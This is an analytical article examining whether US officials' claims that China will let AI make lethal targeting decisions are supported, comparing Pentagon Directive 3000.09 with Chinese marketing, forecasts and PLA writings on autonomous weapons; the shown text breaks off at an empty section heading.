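# US Official Claims That China Will Let AI Make Lethal Decisions

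## What it means to delegate a lethal decision, and what US policy requires

Since 2015, senior US defense officials have argued that China may let artificial intelligence make decisions to kill that the United States would leave to people. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was one of the early officials to argue this. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, made a similar case in its final report of March 2021. People who accept the argument have used it to press for faster US weapons development and to oppose a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Testing the argument requires defining some terms and accurately describing the US policy to which China is being compared.

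### One drone, three arrangements

To delegate a lethal decision is to let a machine select and attack a human target without a person approving that particular attack. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. ("Engage" is the military word for attack.)

Suppose an air force sends a drone to destroy air-defense radars in a valley. The drone flies its own route, scans for radar signals and matches them against a library of known types.

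On its first mission, the drone finds a radar, sends the location and an image to an operator, and circles until the operator answers. If no answer comes, it does not attack. This system has a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each attack.

On the second mission, the drone finds a radar, signals that it will strike in thirty seconds, and dives unless the operator aborts. The operator is a "human on the loop", someone who watches the machine and can stop it.

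On the third mission, jamming has cut the radio link. The drone attacks any radar in its library that it finds in the valley over the next two hours, and nobody can approve or abort an attack. This is usually called "out of the loop" or full autonomy. People still chose the valley, the two hours and the list of radar types, but they did so before launch.

This drone selects equipment rather than people, though a strike may well kill the radar's crew. If software that recognizes soldiers replaced the radar library, the second and third missions would delegate a lethal decision in the full sense. An abort button would not change that, because nobody would have approved the attack.

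The aircraft is the same on all three missions. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Pentagon's definition depends on the person's role in targeting, not on the machine's components. A photograph of a Chinese drone, or even a full list of its parts, may therefore not show which arrangement its crews would use.

If an operator picks out the three radars of one particular battery and a drone then hunts down those three, the Pentagon classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, even if nobody touches the controls after launch. Its rules let an operator choose a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of ships, but a type of target does not count as a group. A drone sent to hunt any radar of a certain model would therefore not qualify as semi-autonomous.

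People often confuse these terms, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained in July 2026. Even careful sources differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, equates the Pentagon's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon with "out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, but the Pentagon's own glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

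The loop labels also leave out how much thought goes into an approval. If forty radars switch on within a minute and software ranks them for attack, an operator who must approve every strike has a second or two for each. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised a similar worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026. The CSIS paper would respond by widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons.

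### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapon must also pass realistic testing and complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator for more input, although the radar drone with a jammed link could only break off.

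In the senior review, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first stage, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second, they look at test results, training, and whether operators can readily understand the controls and switch the system off. Both stages include a legal review.

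Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects rather than at people, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A radar-hunting drone that can strike only after an operator approves would not need senior review. One that strikes unless the operator aborts would need it, because hunting radars in a valley is not local defense. A drone that operates without a link to an operator would also need review. So would a drone that can switch between these modes, because the requirement covers any weapon with an autonomous mode.

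The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. All three missions could comply with US policy, provided the reviewers had approved the drone and its users met their legal duties. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". It interprets human judgment as broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not as manual control. It cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the setting. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, likewise told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

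On the third mission, the human judgment would consist of choosing the valley, the hours and the radar types, and deciding that the drone was reliable enough to send. The directive sets no minimum level of human judgment, so the reviewers would have to decide whether this is enough.

The directive has other gaps. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the basic design requirement. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to that exclusion in a critique that called the policy an inadequate response to the risks.

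### How officials describe the rule, and where it stands now

Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than this one. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may be a fair account of practice, but the directive's text does not require it. An official who starts from this description when making comparisons with China is measuring Chinese conduct against a rule that the United States has not adopted.

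The same caution applies to the earlier statements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as amended in 2017, was in force when the NSCAI reported. Human Rights Watch judged that the 2023 version revised that policy but did not radically change it.

US practice may be stricter than US policy, but there is little public evidence either way. Before the 2023 reissue, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full senior review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The department may have been exercising restraint, or it may have built only weapons of the exempt kinds. Later the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service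 says senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. They have said that it may have to if its competitors do, so American restraint depends partly on what US officials believe about China.

Congress requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A more recent law requires notice of any waiver. None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to inform the public.

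On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update has to fit a policy of accelerating military AI while keeping systems reliable and controllable. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. That text may be incomplete as a guide to current policy, since the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

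DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, pressed the Pentagon on the risks to US troops of a "compressed" timetable for the rewrite. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS, the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve, so it would put the directive's vague standard into law.

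In a contract dispute earlier in the year, the Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called "unprecedented coercive actions". The demand also fits a policy that keeps open the option of fielding such weapons, though it does not prove that the Pentagon planned to field them.

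### The Chinese side of the comparison

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for future war in which AI is part of weapons, intelligence and command. The term follows two older ones: "mechanized" warfare, built on engines and armor, and "informatized" warfare, built on sensors and networks. Intelligentized warfare includes software that searches satellite images for ships, compares battle plans for a staff officer, or predicts which trucks will need spare parts, as well as swarms of armed drones. Of these, only the swarms could attack anything. A Chinese text that calls for faster intelligentization is therefore evidence of interest in military AI, but on its own it is little indication of whether a person would approve each strike.

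American statements about China often run several claims together. The June 2026 memorandum has an example in its opening section, which asserts that unnamed competitors have developed and deployed autonomous technologies and have used them "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Those are two assertions, and the memorandum offers no evidence for either. Four claims need separating:

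1. China is building weapons with autonomous functions.
2. China has published no rules comparable to Directive 3000.09.
3. China is willing to accept less human control than the United States.
4. China would break an agreement limiting autonomous weapons.

The claim that China is building weapons with autonomous functions is the easiest of these to check, because procurement notices, tests, export brochures and captured or photographed hardware all provide evidence. It matters which function the machine performs, because a drone that navigates by itself may still leave every choice of target to its operator. The United States also builds weapons with autonomous functions, so proving this claim would not show that the two countries differ in how much control humans keep over weapons.

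Checking the claim about published rules means searching Chinese laws, regulations and official statements, in Chinese, and comparing them with what the American directive requires. Finding no public rule would not prove that none exists, because armies keep many of their regulations secret. The PLA could have an internal rule that is looser or stricter than the American one. Even if it does, other governments cannot hold China to a rule they have never seen.

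The claim that China is willing to accept less human control is about intentions, and is much harder to establish. Good evidence would include orders to units, training manuals, exercises in which crews let the weapon choose, or a design that omits an abort link where one was practical. Statements by people with authority over PLA policy would count for more than an essay by an individual officer. The claim is also a comparison, so it needs the same kind of evidence about the United States. If a PLA unit sent the radar drone into the valley with no link, that would show a low level of human control, but it would be lower than the American level only if US reviewers would have rejected the same drone.

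The last claim, that China would break an agreement, is a prediction about a treaty that does not exist yet. How likely it is depends on the treaty's terms, whether inspectors could detect a violation, what China would gain by cheating, and its record under earlier arms control agreements. Detection looks especially hard, because a software update could let a drone that waits for approval attack without it. But it would be as hard for every country that signed, including the United States. Even a government that did not want to keep humans in control of its weapons might observe a limit it had accepted, if it wanted its rivals to observe it too.

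## The officials' case that China will accept less human control

### Robert Work and the argument from regime type

The public case began as a prediction about authoritarian governments in general. On December 14, 2015, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work promoted the "third offset" in a speech at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The third offset was a plan to keep the US military ahead of China and Russia in conventional war, mainly by putting AI and autonomy into its networks of sensors, commanders and weapons. According to the published transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he offered a "hypothesis" that regimes which see their own people as the weak link "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

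Work returned to the idea at a Washington Post event on March 30, 2016. He said authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act on their own because these would concentrate the power to act among a handful of leaders, according to the Post's report, which ran in the Daily Herald as *The killer robot threat*. His prediction was a little softer that December. "Authoritarian regimes may gravitate towards more delegation to machines," he told an audience at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, according to its transcript, *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016).

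The argument is that authoritarian leaders distrust their subordinates and will therefore give machines decisions that a democracy would leave to its officers. Work said such leaders see the people under them as "potential sand in the gears" and do not want junior officers improvising. A machine carries out its instructions, so automating a decision keeps it with whoever approved those instructions. The United States, by contrast, builds its networks to inform people. Work's example was the chat rooms where American pilots back from a mission tell other crews what surprised them and what they tried.

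As evidence, Work cited the reconnaissance-strike complex, a Soviet concept for a network joining sensors, command posts and long-range weapons. He said Soviet planners meant it to be completely automated.

The argument is strongest for a large, fast war. A leader in Beijing could not personally approve thousands of strikes in the first hours and would have to trust either officers or software. A leader who distrusted the officers would have a reason to choose software. But that distrust concerns which people hold authority, so a leader who feared officers' initiative could also require headquarters to approve every strike. This would be slow and easy to jam, but it would keep a human in the loop. The Soviet precedent is also a single case, and Work described how planners conceived the system, not how it worked in service.

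Work offered very little about China itself. In the 2015 speech he said that China was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy". The line about robots fighting alone came from Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, who had said that "a fully roboticized unit" might soon exist, "capable of independently conducting military operations". Work added that US intelligence suggested adversaries were already contemplating a move toward AI and autonomy on the battlefield, which is much broader than letting machines decide whom to kill. *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia*, an article by Rugg in the magazine Inverse, quoted Gerasimov correctly but named China before Russia in its headline.

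For the American side, Work promised at the Post event, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He allowed exceptions for things that move faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. At Brookings he added missile defense, and noted that the Navy's Aegis combat system had included an automatic mode since 1986. For any offensive decision to use lethal force, he said, "a human will make the decision."

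Work clarified this when a reporter asked about trusting computers. In the Pacific War, he said, the commander of an American carrier's air group ordered his pilots to attack a Japanese carrier if they found one, failing that a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and so on down to auxiliary ships. He said commanders would give autonomous machines the same kind of list, and the machine would attack something on it. "A human is in control," he said. "The human designates the targets."

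A weapon working from that list would choose its own ship. Under the Pentagon's definitions it would probably count as autonomous, like the drone sent to hunt any radar of a known type. Work's promise therefore ruled out less than its wording suggests. He still expected political, moral and legal debate to leave the United States with "many more strictures" than its authoritarian competitors. That claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that those competitors will delegate lethal decisions and the United States never will.

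Work had left office by October 2018, when he gave the interview published as *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019). The interview was almost entirely about China, but he did not mention the prediction about delegation again. He discussed espionage, missile salvos and China's progress in AI, and said he thought China had already reached broad parity in computer vision, machine learning and language processing. Satellites could count Soviet forces, he noted, but AI is hidden inside weapons and command systems until someone uses it. He advised planners to "always assume you are losing the race". That may be a prudent way to plan without evidence, but it is not evidence about China.

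### Mark Esper and the word "advertised"

At an NSCAI conference on November 5, 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper moved the discussion from types of government to Chinese products. According to the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he said the Chinese government was exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East. He then made a separate claim that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out "lethal targeted strikes". He did not say where these drones were going, whether they worked as advertised, or whether the PLA used them.

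News coverage dropped much of this care. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) was headlined "SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast". Its opening sentence still mentioned advertising but merged the two claims, so that the autonomous drones were going to the Middle East. The next sentence left out the advertising and described Esper as acknowledging sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". Inside Defense's *China exporting lethal, autonomous weapons to Middle East, Esper warns* (2019) left the qualifier out of its headline but included it in the first sentence. FlightGlobal reported Esper as saying that China had already started selling autonomous drones to foreign militaries, then quoted his actual, weaker statement.

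Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* noted that Esper had clearly stressed the word "advertised", and took this as a sign of at least some skepticism about what the drones could do. The article also gave two reasons to worry anyway. A weapon that fires at anything roughly the size and temperature of a person is much easier to build than one that can tell a soldier from a civilian, and a drone that attacks without human approval does not need the secure, jam-resistant link that human oversight requires. A less capable manufacturer could therefore offer crude autonomy before it could offer reliable human control.

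Esper also said that Beijing was investing in cheap, long-range autonomous submarines. Breaking Defense added that radio barely penetrates water, which makes it very difficult for humans to control such vessels over long distances. This is better evidence than a sales pitch because there is a physical reason to let the machine decide, but that reason applies to any navy. In his 2015 speech, Work described American plans for large underwater vehicles that release smaller ones. Esper also did not say what the Chinese submarines would be allowed to attack.

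Reporters connected the remark with Ziyan, a firm that was trying to sell a small armed helicopter drone called the Blowfish to foreign governments. Its brochure mostly shows what the company thought would sell and does not set rules for Chinese troops. Esper's broader charge, "China's unethical use of AI", followed a passage in his speech on domestic surveillance and the repression of the Uyghurs. He did not conclude that a government which uses AI this way at home would have few scruples about using it in war. That inference is reasonable, but surveillance of civilians is weak evidence about whether an army wants its officers to approve strikes.

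Esper imagined an American tank whose software distinguishes civilian trucks from enemy vehicles within milliseconds and turns the gun toward the nearest threat. "The man in the loop" then decides "whether you pull the trigger or not". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to make that decision, so Esper drew a sharper contrast with China than US policy supports.

### The commission's first three judgments

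Sixteen months after hosting Esper, the NSCAI published the fullest official version of the case in a chapter of its final report called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The chapter is organized around four judgments, the last of which rejects a global ban. Much of the reasoning for that position comes from the first three.

The commission's first judgment is that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It argued partly on humanitarian grounds, citing a study that found misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan. It expected better target recognition to reduce such errors. Commanders would still be responsible for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

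The commission opposed requiring explicit human approval for every step of a lethal engagement. It called this "neither realistic nor desirable" and said it might push commanders toward unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. Once someone has authorized an attack on "a target or group of targets", it wrote, the machine can complete the remaining steps and the person is still accountable. How often the machine should check back depends on the setting. A weapon loitering over a city should do so more often than one under the sea.

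Under this position, a commander could approve each attack without approving each step of it. But the commission did not say how broad a "group of targets" could be. If the term could cover every soldier in a valley, approving an attack on such a group would be the same kind of delegation that officials attribute to China.

The second judgment is that existing US procedures are good enough to ensure that the weapons will be safe, reliable and lawfully used. The commission listed legal reviews of new weapons, a standing law-of-war working group, lawyers attached to field commanders, the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and the senior review under Directive 3000.09. It noted that the International Committee of the Red Cross had named the United States as one of eight countries that had a weapons review mechanism and had shared the rules governing it. Outsiders can read many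 of the documents behind these procedures. But the senior review was still untried, so the commission's confidence in it rested on its written rules.

In its third judgment, the commission found "little evidence" that US competitors had equivalent procedures. It gave one reason for both Russia and China. Neither had published anything like Directive 3000.09, and their processes for developing and testing such weapons were "secret, if they exist at all". From this the commission made the stronger claim that the two countries "likely do not have" equivalent targeting procedures, and then the still stronger claim that competitors "have demonstrated" that they are unlikely to hold to the same ethical and legal standards.

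Most of the commission's evidence concerns Russia. The commission wrote that Russia had a history of deploying risky and under-tested weapons, and had sent poorly performing ground robots with limited autonomy into combat in Syria. It wrote that China was pursuing more autonomy across a range of military systems and was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertises as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. It cited the Defense One article on Esper's speech for this. The passage does not mention any Chinese weapon that killed without human approval, or any Chinese officer with authority over policy who favored such a weapon.

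A defender of the third judgment could say that publishing a rule matters in itself, because a secret rule restrains an army only as long as its leaders want it to. That argument supports the view that the Chinese system is less accountable, but not the view that its rules are more permissive.

The commissioners may also have known more than they could publish. Work, by then the commission's vice chair, said at a 2020 webinar that it had a classified line of work on what competitors were doing (transcript, *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era*). Yet the phrases "little evidence" and "if they exist at all" suggest that the commissioners did not know what rules the PLA had. If the classified work had turned up a clear Chinese policy of delegation, the commission could presumably have stated that conclusion without giving the source.

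The chapter comes closer to addressing Chinese intentions when it discusses nuclear weapons. The commission wanted the United States, Russia and China each to declare that only humans may authorize a nuclear launch. It reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say their country would make such a commitment. An endnote adds that a government might automate its launch authority if its leaders trusted machines more than people to carry out the order. This is Work's 2015 argument, though the endnote names no country. Reluctance to make a pledge in unofficial talks is weak evidence of China's intentions, and the commission also reported some signs to the contrary. Over the previous year, Chinese experts had taken an active part in talks on the safety of military AI, possibly because Beijing wanted formal talks.

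### What Eric Schmidt has said in person

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission and shares responsibility for its judgments, but his own statements are about China's technological progress, not how much human control it will accept. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on February 23, 2021, a week before the report came out, he called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis" (Schmidt 2021, *Emerging Technologies and Defense*). He said China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and was already a peer in some areas. He also said its military had embraced "intelligentized war" and was investing in drone swarms to challenge the US Navy.

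At the same hearing, according to the South China Morning Post, he put the American lead at "one or two years", not five or ten. At a House hearing in 2023, he still described the United States as "slightly ahead", according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. He also warned that China spent far more on AI for defense and probably had more people working on it.

These claims are all about who is ahead. Whether a country leads in military AI does not determine whether it requires a person to approve every strike. Schmidt does not appear to have said publicly, in his own name, that China would let machines decide whom to kill.

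The argument in Schmidt's testimony that bears on human control concerns the American side. He told the senators that AI would shorten decisions from minutes to seconds, and that human operators could not stop drone swarms or missile attacks without help from machines. This argument applies whether or not a Chinese officer approved the launch. It also suggests that two militaries with similar scruples could both end up automating their defenses because each has to cope with the speed of the other's weapons.

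### Officials since 2023

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. The stated problem was that American military innovation was shifting too slowly to platforms that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that officials insisted humans would always be in control, but outside experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially over swarms.

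Bajak also reported that China had not signed a US-initiated pledge on the responsible military use of AI, which fits the officials' case. But India and Pakistan had not signed either, and a government may reject a pledge because a rival wrote it.

Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has cited China more openly than any other official as a reason not to limit autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he gave several interviews about the department's dispute with Anthropic over such limits. Fortune (2026) reported that he had feared a refusal by the company's software during combat could put troops at risk.

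Michael's main example was a Chinese hypersonic missile. The proposed Golden Dome defense system would try to shoot such missiles down, partly from orbit, and he told Pirate Wires, an online publication, that defenders would have about 90 seconds to see, target and hit one. Nobody can station people in space to do that, so the system would have to be automated, and AI might also have to tell warheads from decoys. Anthropic was willing to make an exception for this case, and then for a drone swarm. Michael objected that "exceptions doesn't work" because he could not predict every use the military would find over the next 20 years, according to an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek. Anthropic answered that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

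The missile example is not evidence of Chinese views on human control, because a missile would leave the same 90 seconds if a Chinese general had personally ordered its launch. The example also falls under the exception for missile defense that Work had already allowed in 2016, although the exemption for local defenses in Directive 3000.09 may not cover interceptors in orbit.

The reporting on swarms comes closer to the original claim. The same Associated Press story, as The Republic ran it, said the Pentagon was giving more autonomy to armed drones and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same". Those are the reporter's words, not Michael's, and "could" expresses a possibility. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum made a firmer claim, but about unnamed competitors.

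The American position has also shifted. Work said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority. Ten years later, the Arms Control Association described a Senate committee as largely endorsing "the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons", while stressing human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. An official who now claims that China will accept less human control is therefore comparing it with a looser American standard than Work's, and needs stronger evidence about China.

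## What the Chinese sources and the Pentagon's annual reports show

### The evidence about the Blowfish

The NSCAI cited only one source for its judgment on China's conduct, the Defense One article on Mark Esper's speech. Esper had not named a manufacturer. Defense One added the example of Ziyan's Blowfish A3 and quoted Ziyan's advertising claim that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". The missions Ziyan listed were timed detection at a fixed point, reconnaissance over a fixed range, and "targeted precision strikes".

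The same line appears in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), which Gregory Allen wrote for the Center for a New American Security after four trips to China. In January 2019, Allen took it from Ziyan's website, where it described an older model, the Blowfish A2. Ziyan may have reused the line for the A3, which it was still developing that May.

Ziyan did not make clear in either place who picks the target. The commission wrote that Ziyan advertised "autonomous, lethal, targeted strikes", which was a little stronger than the company's wording, since "lethal" was Esper's word. The change is small, because a precision strike from a drone with a machine gun would probably be lethal anyway, but it suggests that the commission worked from the article and not from the advertisement.

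Esper's speech is probably not an independent source either, because his speechwriters probably drew on Allen's paper. Allen had already written that China was exporting many of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East, that it would export stealth drones once they were ready, and that Chinese manufacturers were selling armed drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy". Esper made the same three points in the same order and in similar words, though he was more careful and added the word "advertised". He also repeated Allen's point about cheap, long-range autonomous submarines. By then Allen was working at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His paper's evidence for the drones' autonomy was Ziyan's website.

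Ziyan gave a fuller description when it announced a swarm system in May 2019. According to Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019), the company said up to ten of its drones could take off at the push of a button, avoid one another and find their way to a "designated target". They would attack autonomously after receiving "an order to attack", and an operator could control them remotely. This sounds most like the first mission of the radar drone, in which a person approves the attack. But a "designated target" could be one truck or everything in a village, and a single order could cover one attack or many.

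The trade publication Army Recognition described an armed Ziyan helicopter at a 2018 arms show as remotely controlled. Its later article on the A3 reported that the drones can detect, identify and track moving targets, have a data link with a range of 30 kilometers, and can still fly in formation without colliding if they lose the signal from the ground. The article does not mention whether they can also attack without that signal, which is what matters for human control.

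Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, examined the same claims in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) and concluded that nobody could confirm the drone's capabilities beyond Ziyan's own marketing. No independent test or combat report appears to have settled the question since. Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* reported that the military version was being deployed with United Arab Emirates forces, so even a good account of its use might reveal more about Emirati practice than about the PLA's.

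### Zeng Yi's forecast

Defense One also quoted Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, as forecasting that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting", perhaps as early as 2025. This is more startling than the forecast in Allen's paper because Defense One combined two separate statements. The paper quotes the sentence about battlegrounds without a date, then paraphrases Zeng as expecting lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025.

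Zeng spoke on October 25, 2018, at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a yearly conference where China's defense ministry hosts foreign officials and scholars. Yang (2018), in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*, an article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reported that AI and the changing form of war were on the forum's agenda for the first time. Yang interviewed an arms control expert from the session but did not mention Zeng.

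No Chinese text of the speech appears to be public. Allen attended the forum but gave no source for the quotation, so the English may be Zeng's, an interpreter's or Allen's own. The original wording could matter a good deal because, as Kania points out, the Chinese term for "unmanned", 无人, literally means something like "without people" and covers remotely controlled machines as well as autonomous ones. If Zeng used that term, he may have been predicting battlefields with no soldiers on them while people elsewhere still chose the targets, though this is only a guess.

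Claudio Bertolotti, an Italian delegate, gave a milder account of the speech in *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*. In his account, Zeng said that AI would increasingly influence command and control, and that automatic systems would take a leading role in training and direct combat. Bertolotti included neither the line about people nor the 2025 date, though he was summarizing several speeches and may have left them out.

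Another of Zeng's remarks is closer to what US officials have claimed. According to CNAS, Zeng said AI might "completely change the current command structure, which is dominated by humans", to one dominated by an "AI cluster". Zeng did not elaborate. Taken literally, this would mean giving AI control over much more than the choice of individual targets.

But Zeng had no authority over how the PLA uses its weapons. The Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, has that authority. Zeng's company sells military robots, so he also had a commercial reason to call them inevitable, especially in front of foreign delegations. Ding Xiangrong, a general on the commission's staff, had spoken at the forum a day earlier. In the remarks Allen quoted, Ding said he wanted to use "intelligent technology" to narrow the gap with more advanced militaries, and did not discuss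 who should approve attacks.

The 2025 date proved too early. In 2023, Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* found that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. The war in Ukraine has not matched Zeng's prediction either. A RAND review published in March 2026 noted that people still operated most of the drones there by hand, and that most drones did not coordinate with one another.

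Norinco has moved in the direction Zeng described, though. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025) reported on a PLA exercise with the company's Intelligent Precision Strike System, which sent out drones, tracked targets, drew up strike plans and distributed firing information. Chinese troops are using this product, so it is better evidence than either the advertisement or the forecast. But a system with those functions could either wait for an officer to approve each strike or proceed without approval.

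### What PLA writers expect of people and machines

The most authoritative Chinese texts are the vaguest, ordering the adoption of AI without specifying who should approve an attack. In 2017 Xi told the Party Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", and the government's AI plan of that year called for using AI in command decisions and military equipment. The 2019 defense white paper said intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. Kania wrote in 2020 that the Central Military Commission had released no policy or strategy of its own on military AI.

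The 2011 edition of the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The PLA therefore had the idea of such a weapon by 2011, but the Pentagon's directive also defines autonomous weapons, and defining a weapon does not authorize its use. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the dictionary's definition.

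Lower-ranking writers are more forthcoming. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), covers more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, along with newspaper pieces and officers' public statements. Much of this writing is about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

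Several of these writers want machines to do most of the work:

- Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District (a different Zeng) wrote that intelligent systems could achieve "instant kills". He expected swarms to assign tasks to their own members and overwhelm an enemy's defenses.
- Gao and Chen, from an air defense brigade facing Taiwan, proposed a system that works something like a ride-hailing app. Commanders would not decide in advance which unit strikes what. The system would receive a live list of targets, assign each one to a suitable weapon, and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain".
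- Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology predicted that groups of unmanned systems would increasingly become the "main actors" in warfare. In the same article they warned that autonomous weapons could make a "hegemonic country" readier to intervene abroad.

Other writers put more weight on the people using AI. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users must understand the models' limits and set up clear lines of accountability. A piece in PLA Daily, the military's main newspaper, compared AI to a violin and said the player's skill is what matters. Other PLA authors worried that an enemy could fool AI with fake signals, or that officers would overlook its mistakes because a human would never make them.

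None of these texts is doctrine. A newspaper proposal by a brigade's officers does not show that anyone has adopted their targeting system, and a college lecturer who wants accountability cannot impose it on the rest of the PLA. The two groups also disagree less than they first appear to. Gao and Chen called their system a "decision-support system", even though it would assign the strikes itself, and an officer could be accountable for a strike without approving it individually.

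Wang and colleagues also compared the writing with what the PLA has shown in public. They found many reports of units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but "only conceptual discussions" of faster combat decisions and cooperation among AI systems, with no concrete applications. They cautioned that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA does in practice. The PLA may also be keeping its most advanced combat systems secret, while it has less reason to hide warehouse software.

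Some of this evidence supports American worries. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to AI acting outside human control or to the risk of escalation. Kania found that Chinese writers had discussed meaningful human control less than Americans had, and that the PLA had no direct counterpart to the US military's corps of lawyers. She thought the PLA might rush unsafe or untested weapons into service. An army that has thought less about human control could end up with less of it, even if nobody decides to reduce it. But this is a weaker claim than saying that China is willing to give up human control, and Kania found "no clear evidence" that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to take people out of decisions.

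### Does Party control favor machines or people?

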